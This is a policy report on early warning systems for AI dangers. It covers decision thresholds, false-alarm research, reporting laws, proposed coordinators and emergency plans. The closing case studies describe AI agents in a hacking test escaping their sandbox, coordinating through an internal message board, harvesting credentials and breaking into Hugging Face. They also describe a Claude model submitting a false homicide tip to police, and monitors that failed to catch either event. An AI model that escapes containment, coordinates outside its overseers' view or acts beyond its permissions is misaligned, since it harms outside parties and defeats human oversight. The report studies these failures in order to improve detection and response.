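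The main objection to the rule is that if the loss is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution. If the preventable loss is a million times the precaution's cost, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe from one in a hundred million. The calculation is most reliable for limited harms such as a power cut. For the largest harms, arguing about r is often more useful, because a precaution that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe wastes money however bad the catastrophe would be.

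The probability and the share prevented must also refer to the same harm. In the invented blackout case, the 9 per cent forecast covers an attack using any public AI model over twelve months. Delaying one model to repair its safeguard might remove only a tenth of that danger. If a blackout cost 50 times as much as the delay, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and a 9 per cent forecast would not justify the call. If it cost 1,000 times as much, which is plausible when two million people lose power, the threshold would be 1 per cent and the tester should call.

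### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The calculation so far leaves out trust. Officials who have delayed five models because of false alarms may ignore the sixth warning, even if it is correct. Proctor found that "cry wolf" was one of the most common ideas in his interviews and in writing about warning, but he does not measure the effect. Tornado warnings provide better evidence. In the United States, about three-quarters of them are false alarms, not far below the 85 per cent in the invented example.

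*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much that share varied between places) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. This is the most worrying result because it concerns actual casualties.

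Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, is more reassuring. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may not remember or admit what they did during a tornado warning, so the surveys do not cancel out the casualty figures, but they do suggest that false alarms don't automatically make people complacent.

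Stating a probability with each warning may partly remedy the problem of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding the probability of freezing improved both. A sender who simply says that an AI model is dangerous will seem mistaken if nothing happens, but one who puts the chance at 15 per cent has already told the official that this is the more likely outcome.

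The invented example gives a rough idea of how much lost trust would outweigh the alarms' benefits. The alarms produced a gain of £333 million and 99 false alarms, so the system would still be worthwhile unless each false alarm did more than about £3.4 million of further damage by making people ignore later warnings. That is over three times the cost of the delay itself, but one embarrassing mistake could do that much damage if it led a government to stop taking calls from its safety institute.

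This is more likely with AI than with tornadoes. Residents of a tornado region hear many warnings and can see storms for themselves, while a minister might get one urgent AI warning a year and remember it for a long time. A single false alarm in May 1973 apparently weakened Elazar's position in Israel that October. Ordering a precaution can also damage an official's reputation, even if the precaution does the country little harm. Proctor quotes Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's observation that when a predicted disaster does not arrive, people may ridicule the leader who believed the warning even more than the expert who gave it.

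It isn't always obvious which alarms were false, either. Russia did not invade Ukraine in the spring of 2021, so anyone who read the raised watch condition as a prediction for the next few weeks would have called it a mistake. But the invasion came the following February. A warning should state the period it covers and what would count as the danger passing. Otherwise, its sender can always claim that the disaster is late, and critics can dismiss the warning after two quiet weeks.

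### Early and unclear, or clear and late

According to Proctor, an early warning gives leaders more time and more options, but it depends on thin evidence that may not persuade them, however well the warning is worded. Leaders often say they want to hear about problems as soon as possible, then object to warnings that aren't certain. By the time the evidence satisfies them, it may be too late to respond effectively.

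In the rule for acting, p tends to rise as evidence comes in, while r falls because there is less left to prevent. The next table uses the same £1 million cost and £50 million loss as the invented example.

| Evidence | Probability of harm | Share of loss acting would prevent | Threshold | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strange test result before launch | 5% | 80% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Several incidents after launch | 30% | 20% | 10% | Yes |
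| Damage already spreading | 95% | 2% | 100% | No |

An official who waits for near certainty is in the last row, where the danger is clear but the delay does as much harm as it could prevent. IST's higher levels have the same drawback. Most of the criteria for Levels 4 and 5 describe harm or loss of control that has already occurred, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. They add that AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them after detection. The sender often has to issue an urgent warning while IST's scale is still at Level 1 or 2.

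Danger does not always rise one step at a time, although a ladder of levels can give that impression. Proctor points out that some threats stay the same for years and then escalate very quickly after a shock. Others grow so slowly that the people watching them get used to each increase, which warning specialists call the creep of normalcy. If a monthly count of AI incidents rises by 5 per cent each month, it may never alarm anyone, even though it will be about 80 per cent higher after a year. A threshold fixed before the rise begins gives some protection, because nobody has to notice that the latest month is unusual.

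Waiting for clearer signs also has a drawback, because UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current oversight methods are likely to become less effective and that some of this loss could go unnoticed.

The best response to weak early evidence is usually a cheap step. With the same £50 million loss, the rule gives very different thresholds for different requests:

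| Request | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests overnight | £50,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Delay the launch | £1 million | 50% | 4% |
| Withdraw a model already in wide use | £10 million | 80% | 25% |

These figures are invented too, and each threshold only shows when a step is better than doing nothing. But they show why how sure the sender must be should depend on what the sender is asking for. A tester who sees a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous fault has good reason to ask for an overnight test, but not yet for a delay. If the test finds nothing, the institute has lost little money and probably little trust. If it confirms the fault, the tester can call again before the launch with better evidence and ask for a more expensive step, such as a delay.

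## Who would receive an urgent AI warning, and what could they do?

A tester who calls to ask for an urgent delay needs to reach someone who can get one. California and the European Union (EU) already require AI companies to report certain dangers to the authorities. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a company to withdraw its most advanced models, but it has not published the rules it now follows. Most of the other things that someone receiving a warning in the US would need, such as a contact list and a plan for the first few hours, have only been proposed.

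### California's reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

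The law requires three kinds of report to the authorities:

| Report | What prompts it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summary | A large company's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
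| Report of imminent danger | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

These are separate documents with separate thresholds, and they correspond fairly well to estimates, tracking and warnings. The weak point is the definition of an incident, which governs the second and third rows. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The summer's attacks by AI agents on outside systems, which did no serious harm, would probably not have counted as incidents.

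The faulty safeguard in the invented blackout case meets none of these definitions, so the company would not have to report it. Even if the company did have to, the 24-hour deadline would fall on Friday afternoon, hours after the 9 a.m. launch.

The law's whistleblower protection comes closer to a warning channel because it doesn't depend on an incident. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. But the tester in the blackout case works for a government institute, so this protection doesn't apply to her.

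The state can do little with a report except review it and pass it on. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review companies' incident reports. The office or the attorney general may forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not let the office delay a launch. A company reporting imminent danger also has to work out which authority is appropriate while the danger is unfolding.

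California is still deciding how the system will work. The state's cybersecurity centre runs a portal that accepts incident reports and risk summaries as separate submissions, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* asks for public input on basic terms such as "frontier model". Cal OES's first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymous totals, because the law exempts individual reports from public records requests.

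The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of California's SB 53, in November 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to triage incident information among the choices the state faces as it starts to implement the law. They also think the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the main purpose of SB 53 is to generate evidence for better policies later. This is a sensible aim for a first law, but an office that collects evidence for future legislation may not have anyone ready to read an urgent warning when it arrives.

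### The European deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to its AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives more detailed rules, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules. The code allows two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, and longer for some other harms.

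Under the code, each company also defines tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimates when it might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier. If a government knew that a company expected to build such a model in eight months, it could use that time to train emergency staff.

The incident deadlines depend on what has already gone wrong rather than on how soon something worse may follow. A company has two days to report that its model has caused a blackout, but neither deadline starts when it learns that a blackout is likely tomorrow. California's law does take imminence into account once an incident has occurred. New York's version, the RAISE Act, will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

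The EU has more power to act on what it learns. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. So the Commission could meet the tester's request for a delay, but it might not have learned about the fault through the reporting rules by Friday morning.

### The federal framework and the power behind it

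President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, on 2 June. It tells several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Through a voluntary framework, a company can:

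1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order also created a cyber security clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse would be useful to a power company that had to repair its network. But the tests and the clearinghouse both concern cyber security, and the order names nobody to receive a warning that a model can help make a biological virus or has escaped its operators' control.

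The framework remains secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Protect Democracy had also asked in the lawsuit who the trusted partners are and what legal authority the framework rests on.

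Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because companies could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test. That reason does not apply to the name of the office that takes urgent calls. An outside tester needs that name to know whom to contact, and she needs the threshold to tell whether her evidence would be enough.

Although the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, the government soon showed that it could stop a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. In practice this removed the models from public access altogether, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts, although the Brennan Center (2026) called it a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small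 group of partners at the government's request. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* says OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The Anthropic models returned on 1 July, and a week later OpenAI reportedly received approval for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The center is a liberal advocacy group that often criticizes the administration, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

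These events show that the US government can respond to a warning within days. But the public has not seen the evidence, the threshold or the estimate of harm behind the June intervention, so outsiders can't assess the government's judgement or tell whether the intervention was a timely precaution or a false alarm. A government that wants officials and companies to trust its next warning should at least be able to explain afterwards which it was.

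### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed who should receive evidence that a model has a new ability with military or criminal uses. Its paper *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. "Dual-use" abilities could help either attackers or defenders.

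1. A "finder", such as a company's testing team or an independent researcher, finds evidence of the ability.
2. The finder reports it to a government "coordinator", either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes on the noteworthy ones.
4. A working group of "defenders", led by an agency chosen in advance, analyses the danger and prepares countermeasures.

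In the invented blackout case, the company would report that its model now completes twenty-two of forty intrusions. The coordinator would send the result as a strategic warning to a designated group led by the agency responsible for energy. Power companies in the group could then start closing security gaps before the public heard about the model. They would also learn of abilities they could use themselves, such as finding flaws in their own networks.

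The proposal gives the coordinator a different document and a different job from the people who run the tests. It also requires common terms for reporting and triage, so that an ability doesn't sound harmless just because one company describes it differently from another. Step three is the hard part because a busy official could discard the important report along with the trivial ones.

A shorter memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, recommends that Congress give the coordinator's job to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This choice looks worse after June 2026, because the bureau also administers export controls. A company that voluntarily reported a dangerous ability would be telling the agency that could take its model off the market. It might then test less thoroughly, or delay reporting until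 the law required it. The EU code partly addresses this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. An American coordinator could go further by keeping its reporting staff separate from the officials who decide on export controls, though a serious enough report would still have to reach those officials.

### Safety buffers modelled on banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds a second layer to the IAPS design. This layer is based on Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Mehta wants a company with a riskier AI model to accept tighter controls and spend more time and money on safety. The plan covers models that companies use internally, which are often more advanced than the ones they sell.

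The first layer sends reports to one of four working groups, which cover cyber security, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft and sabotage of models. Each group has a prepared plan, with steps such as cutting a model off from a network. The groups take extreme cases to the National Security Council. Experts from AI companies can belong to a group but must step aside when it considers their company's report.

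The second layer calculates how much protection a model needs. One of its three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how far the damage from a misaligned model could spread:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is a score from 0 to 1 for how independently the model can act compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. R, also scored from 0 to 1, is how many systems and users the model can reach compared with the most widely deployed system.

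An invented model has a C of 1,000 units and an A of 0.6. While it works in a closed research environment, its R is 0.05, so its score is 30. If the company connects it to most of its internal software and R rises to 0.4, the score rises to 240. A capability tracker would not show this increase in danger because the model's abilities have not changed, but the company now has to apply much stronger safeguards.

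The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and better access. Mehta's illustrative weights are 1.0 for testers who can examine the inside of the model and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer would. If the testers are equally independent, 500 hours with a customer's access count the same as 100 hours with full access. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

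A low score on the second or third measure, or a high one on the first, leads to tighter controls. The controls mostly follow recent trends, but they can tighten immediately if a test result exceeds a preset threshold. They also tighten when the whole industry is advancing unusually fast. Because the coordinator sees reports from every company, it could notice that the same trick gets past the safeguards on two companies' models in the same month, which neither company would know alone.

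This layer is appealing because protection can increase without anyone having to persuade a minister. It would have helped with the "inconvenient warnings" that officials believe but don't act on. But the numbers are much less certain than those in a bank's accounts. If an assessor could be wrong by a factor of two about both A and R, the ECAR score could be wrong by a factor of four. Companies would also have a reason to choose favourable assumptions, as banks did, so Mehta wants standard scoring tables and outside audits.

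Mehta admits that the comparison with banking fails in an emergency. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but no institution can provide comparable help once a misaligned system has spread. The paper does not test any of its measures, and Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could give false assurance. A sensible trial would start with the reporting layer and add the scores only after two separate teams had rated the same models and reached similar results.

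### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, called for an AI risks council that would meet every week in an August 2026 Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The council would bring together the leaders of AI companies' technical teams and senior intelligence and security officials.

The council's members would review the latest incidents, near misses and newly discovered AI abilities, including intelligence about foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do now if it were true. After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the gaps in its knowledge and its recommendations.

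The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. That person could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the most serious dangers with the president. Easterly thinks the government could set this up without a new agency or law. Her old agency ran a similar group for cyber threats. She says it was imperfect but proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security.

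Naming one person with authority is the best part of the proposal, because it addresses the failure before 11 September 2001, when officials heard the warnings but protective measures lagged. But the warning could stop with that official if they are on a plane or share a mistaken assumption with the council. A named deputy and a right to appeal directly to the president's national security adviser would reduce this risk.

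Weekly meetings suit strategic warning but are too slow for a model that launches tomorrow morning, so the official would need a duty line between meetings. A council that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible scenario will always get one, as with the periodic warning lists Jack Davis described. Its assessments should therefore include a probability for each scenario, and members should be free to report that nothing new requires a decision.

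| Proposal | First recipient | Who acts | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS clearinghouse | A government coordinator | Working groups led by chosen agencies | Congress to assign the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties |
| Mehta's two layers | The Bureau of Industry and Security, with a federal testing centre | Working groups, plus controls tied to each model's scores | A voluntary trial, then a law |
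| Easterly's council | Company and government experts | One White House official | A decision by the president's staff |

### Should policymakers help to write the warning?

Easterly's council would bring together people who analyse the danger and people with power over the response. Davis wanted similar cooperation on strategic warning about foreign threats, starting with the choice of topics. Policy officials control the money for precautions and know which ones they could realistically adopt. They can also tell analysts about practical limits that analysts working alone might never discover. For example, an energy official might tell a safety institute that power companies need six weeks to install a security update, so a warning four weeks ahead would be too late.

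Officials who have helped choose which danger to monitor and watched the evidence build up are less likely to be surprised by an urgent warning. They don't have to learn the subject and judge the source's reliability all at once when it arrives.

But these officials have their own interests. One who has promised a fast launch may want the assessment to sound calmer, and one in a dispute with a company may want it to sound worse. They may not need to give an order, because an analyst who sits beside them every week can guess what they want to read. Suspicion of bias also makes warnings less credible. The US government has been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so many people would doubt even an accurate official warning about Claude.

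Mehta treats abuse by the coordinator as a serious danger in its own right. A government could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, demand hidden access to their models or punish those out of favour. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on the use of the reports, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, court review, and a date on which the scheme ends unless lawmakers renew it.

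Davis's proposal is still worth adopting if policy officials and analysts keep different rights. Officials can choose topics, explain what they could do and say how much notice they would need. Analysts should have the final word on the evidence and the probability, and should keep their original text. An official who thinks the analysts' estimate of 15 per cent is too high can write a dissent next to it, as an intelligence agency can in a National Intelligence Estimate. The two groups would have separate responsibilities within a shared process, without needing separate offices.

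### Plans for the first few hours

A recipient also needs a plan. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with an AI system escaping control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users getting around safeguards to make biological weapons. They noted that the National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. In their first scenario, worried employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to contact. They recommended a hotline with specialist staff, an AI emergency unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills.

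Two years later, the United States has parts of such a system. The June order strengthened cyber defence, and California has gone further. The California Office of Information Security's *Defending at the Speed of AI* (2026) helps state bodies prepare for attacks that use AI. The centre behind the SB 53 portal also coordinates the response to cyber incidents and supports operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California's Critical Infrastructure*. The centre may be the public body in the country best prepared to receive a warning that a model threatens the power grid, but its expertise in engineered viruses is much less obvious.

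Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. LawAI, a legal research group, called voluntary reports insufficient after this year's incidents. It wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and well-defined government response capabilities in place before the next major incident.

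China has a more formal structure. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, issued that September, define four levels of severity and apply the four phases of Chinese emergency law:

- Prevention and preparedness, such as deciding in advance which safeguards a dangerous ability requires.
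- Monitoring and early warning, including automatic checks of what goes into and comes out of a model.
- Response and rescue, when people contain the problem and limit the harm.
- Recovery and reconstruction, when they review what went wrong and revise the plans.

The second phase combines tracking and warning, and response is a separate third phase. But Zhang and colleagues consider the preparations for catastrophic risk underdeveloped. The guidelines are not binding, and current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The examples above of safeguards tied to dangerous abilities come largely from Zhang and colleagues' recommendations.

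In early 2026, Chinese agencies acted on a warning about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The warning described a specific harm, and the recipients could order their own organisations to stop using it. It would be much harder to recall an open-source agent from millions of private computers.

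In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that everyone who would have to respond should write down their plans beforehand and compare them. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios. For each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would trigger their response, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in these plans.

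In the invented blackout, the AI company might promise to pause its launch within two hours of a call from the safety institute. The grid operator might plan to disconnect remote access to its control systems, but only after the company confirmed the fault. If the company's lawyers needed a day to approve that confirmation, anyone reading the register would see the delay months before the institute had to call.

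How well recipients have prepared also affects how sure the sender must be before issuing a warning. The invented 4 per cent threshold for delaying a model is based on the delay preventing half of the loss. If the recipients have no plan and can prevent only a tenth of it, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and an alarm with a 15 per cent chance of being right is no longer worth acting on.

Companies have reasons to resist such a register. A precise promise removes their freedom to decide later, and a company that prepares well pays for protection that its competitors also enjoy. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they ignore their own triggers. A plan on file may still fail in practice, so the authority should also call the phone numbers in it without notice and time how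 long it takes to reach someone who can stop a launch.

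## In real AI cases, what failed: detection, judgement or response?

Four cases from 2026 help show which steps in the warning chain fail when the danger comes from AI. In April, Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a Claude model sent a false tip to a police force. Most of what is known about these two incidents comes from the companies that caused them. In November and December, British and American agencies issued notices about AI-assisted attacks and encryption.

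### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several AI models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, taking many steps without human direction. They got online, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a plainer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

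| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | Responders trace the activity to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
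| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service | Responders find that an intruder has had administrator control, rebuild the service and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | It does not know who was responsible |
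| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert starts an investigation; OpenAI links the two attacks the next day and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise that the agents were its own. By then, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Easterly mentioned the delay in the Oman Observer when she proposed her weekly council.

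Each company held part of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but OpenAI's report doesn't say when. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by sharing their evidence.

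Detection was patchy, but OpenAI's staff had noticed much before the break-in. One team saw the messages and the internet access in late May. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the service as a message board. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realise what the communication between agents meant. They treated the incident as a security fault, fixed the fault and restarted the tests.

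The decision on 27 June was harder to judge at the time, though it looks like a plain error now. The test was supposed to make models attack computer systems, so responders expected to see signs of an attack. Israeli analysts faced a similar problem in 1973 because Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal every year.

There was other evidence that nobody was tracking. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had broken out of bounds more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. Someone charting that rate could have noticed the rise in June. The agents also wrote down their reasoning, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had mostly monitored such reasoning in its internal coding tools, not in research tests. The difficulty of the tasks was another possible indicator. The test had 898 tasks,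 including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve how it searches for this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch new kinds of behaviour. An alert also went off on 27 June, but the test continued.

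OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts is probably more important. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June the responders had established that the activity was real, so under this rule they should have stopped the test. The rule sets a separate threshold for acting but does not require separate warning staff, and a mistaken pause wastes only some research time.

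Stopping the test might not have been enough. OpenAI paused testing in early July, but the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. Somebody also had to connect the observations from May, June and July and realise that the agents were working together. A specialist with time to follow old evidence, as Grabo wanted, might have done so. Such a specialist and a lower threshold for pausing would together probably have prevented the break-in, or at least shortened it. A separate warning document would have helped less, unless the leaders who made the decision in July had learned of the May team's findings from it.

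Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is still reviewing why the early signs did not lead to a faster response.

The response after 20 July was much better. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) released preliminary findings so that other companies could prepare, although it did not yet know the scale of the attack. Five weeks later, METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two described in earlier accounts (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026). If OpenAI had waited for a reliable count, its warning would have come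 more than a month later.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The second incident was far less serious, but it took much longer to find. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

- **18 July:** The model submits a tip saying that it may have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. The police website marks the tip as spam, and nobody forwards it to investigators.
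- **28 September:** Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. The police then find the tip in their records.
- **9 October:** Anthropic publishes an account of this and other unintended actions. It has also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites.

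The delay, which the police called "unacceptable", lasted 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to call the police, so the main failure was detection.

Anthropic had been searching its records for misbehaviour during that time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that looked for models breaking out of their test environments or exploiting mistakes in how staff had set them up. Anthropic had given the Philadelphia model internet access and told it to use real websites, so the model had not broken out of its environment. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic admitted in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*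 (2026).

A much bigger search also did not find the tip. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic published this result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the tip. The scan may not have included the Philadelphia transcript, or the search may have passed over it because a false tip is less serious than a break-in. Either way, finding no other serious break-ins did not rule out other kinds of danger.

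Separate warning staff or documents would have revealed the tip sooner only if somebody had also been looking for harmful messages to outsiders. A separate threshold for warnings could have saved up to nine days. Anthropic may have wanted to finish checking its other cases before it contacted anyone. That is reasonable before publishing a report but not before calling the police, because a call takes little effort and a false witness statement could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. A company could require staff to tell any police force or emergency service within a day if a model has sent it false information.

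An earlier call would not have affected the murder investigation, because the tip was already in the spam folder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effect of all its cases as minimal. That seems fair, but here the police website's spam filter limited the harm, not the company's monitoring. Anthropic responded strongly after the discovery, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

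### The two incidents on the warning scale

Both incidents are hard to place on the five warning levels above baseline that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) proposed. The Hugging Face intrusion could belong at any of the five, depending on how strictly someone reads the criteria.

| Level | Case for placing the Hugging Face intrusion here | Case for placing the Philadelphia tip here |
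|---|---|---|
| 1 | It began in a company's test | It happened during a company's test |
| 2 | It was an isolated incident on real systems | It was an isolated incident on a real website |
| 3 | The agents showed several indicators and became more coordinated | Anthropic found other cases with a similar pattern |
| 4 | The agents got around safety measures and did measurable harm | None |
| 5 | Some agents pursued aims outside their task, and the effects spread through connected systems | None |

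It is unclear whether these incidents count as testing or real use, as with the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A clearer question would be whether anyone outside the company was affected.

Level 5 also depends on what counts as a system's "own goals". The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, so they were arguably pursuing OpenAI's goal by forbidden means. But OpenAI describes some agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. The other route to Level 5 depends partly on whether corrections work. OpenAI's repairs in early July failed within two days, but its shutdown after 20 July worked, so whether the incident met this condition depends on the date.

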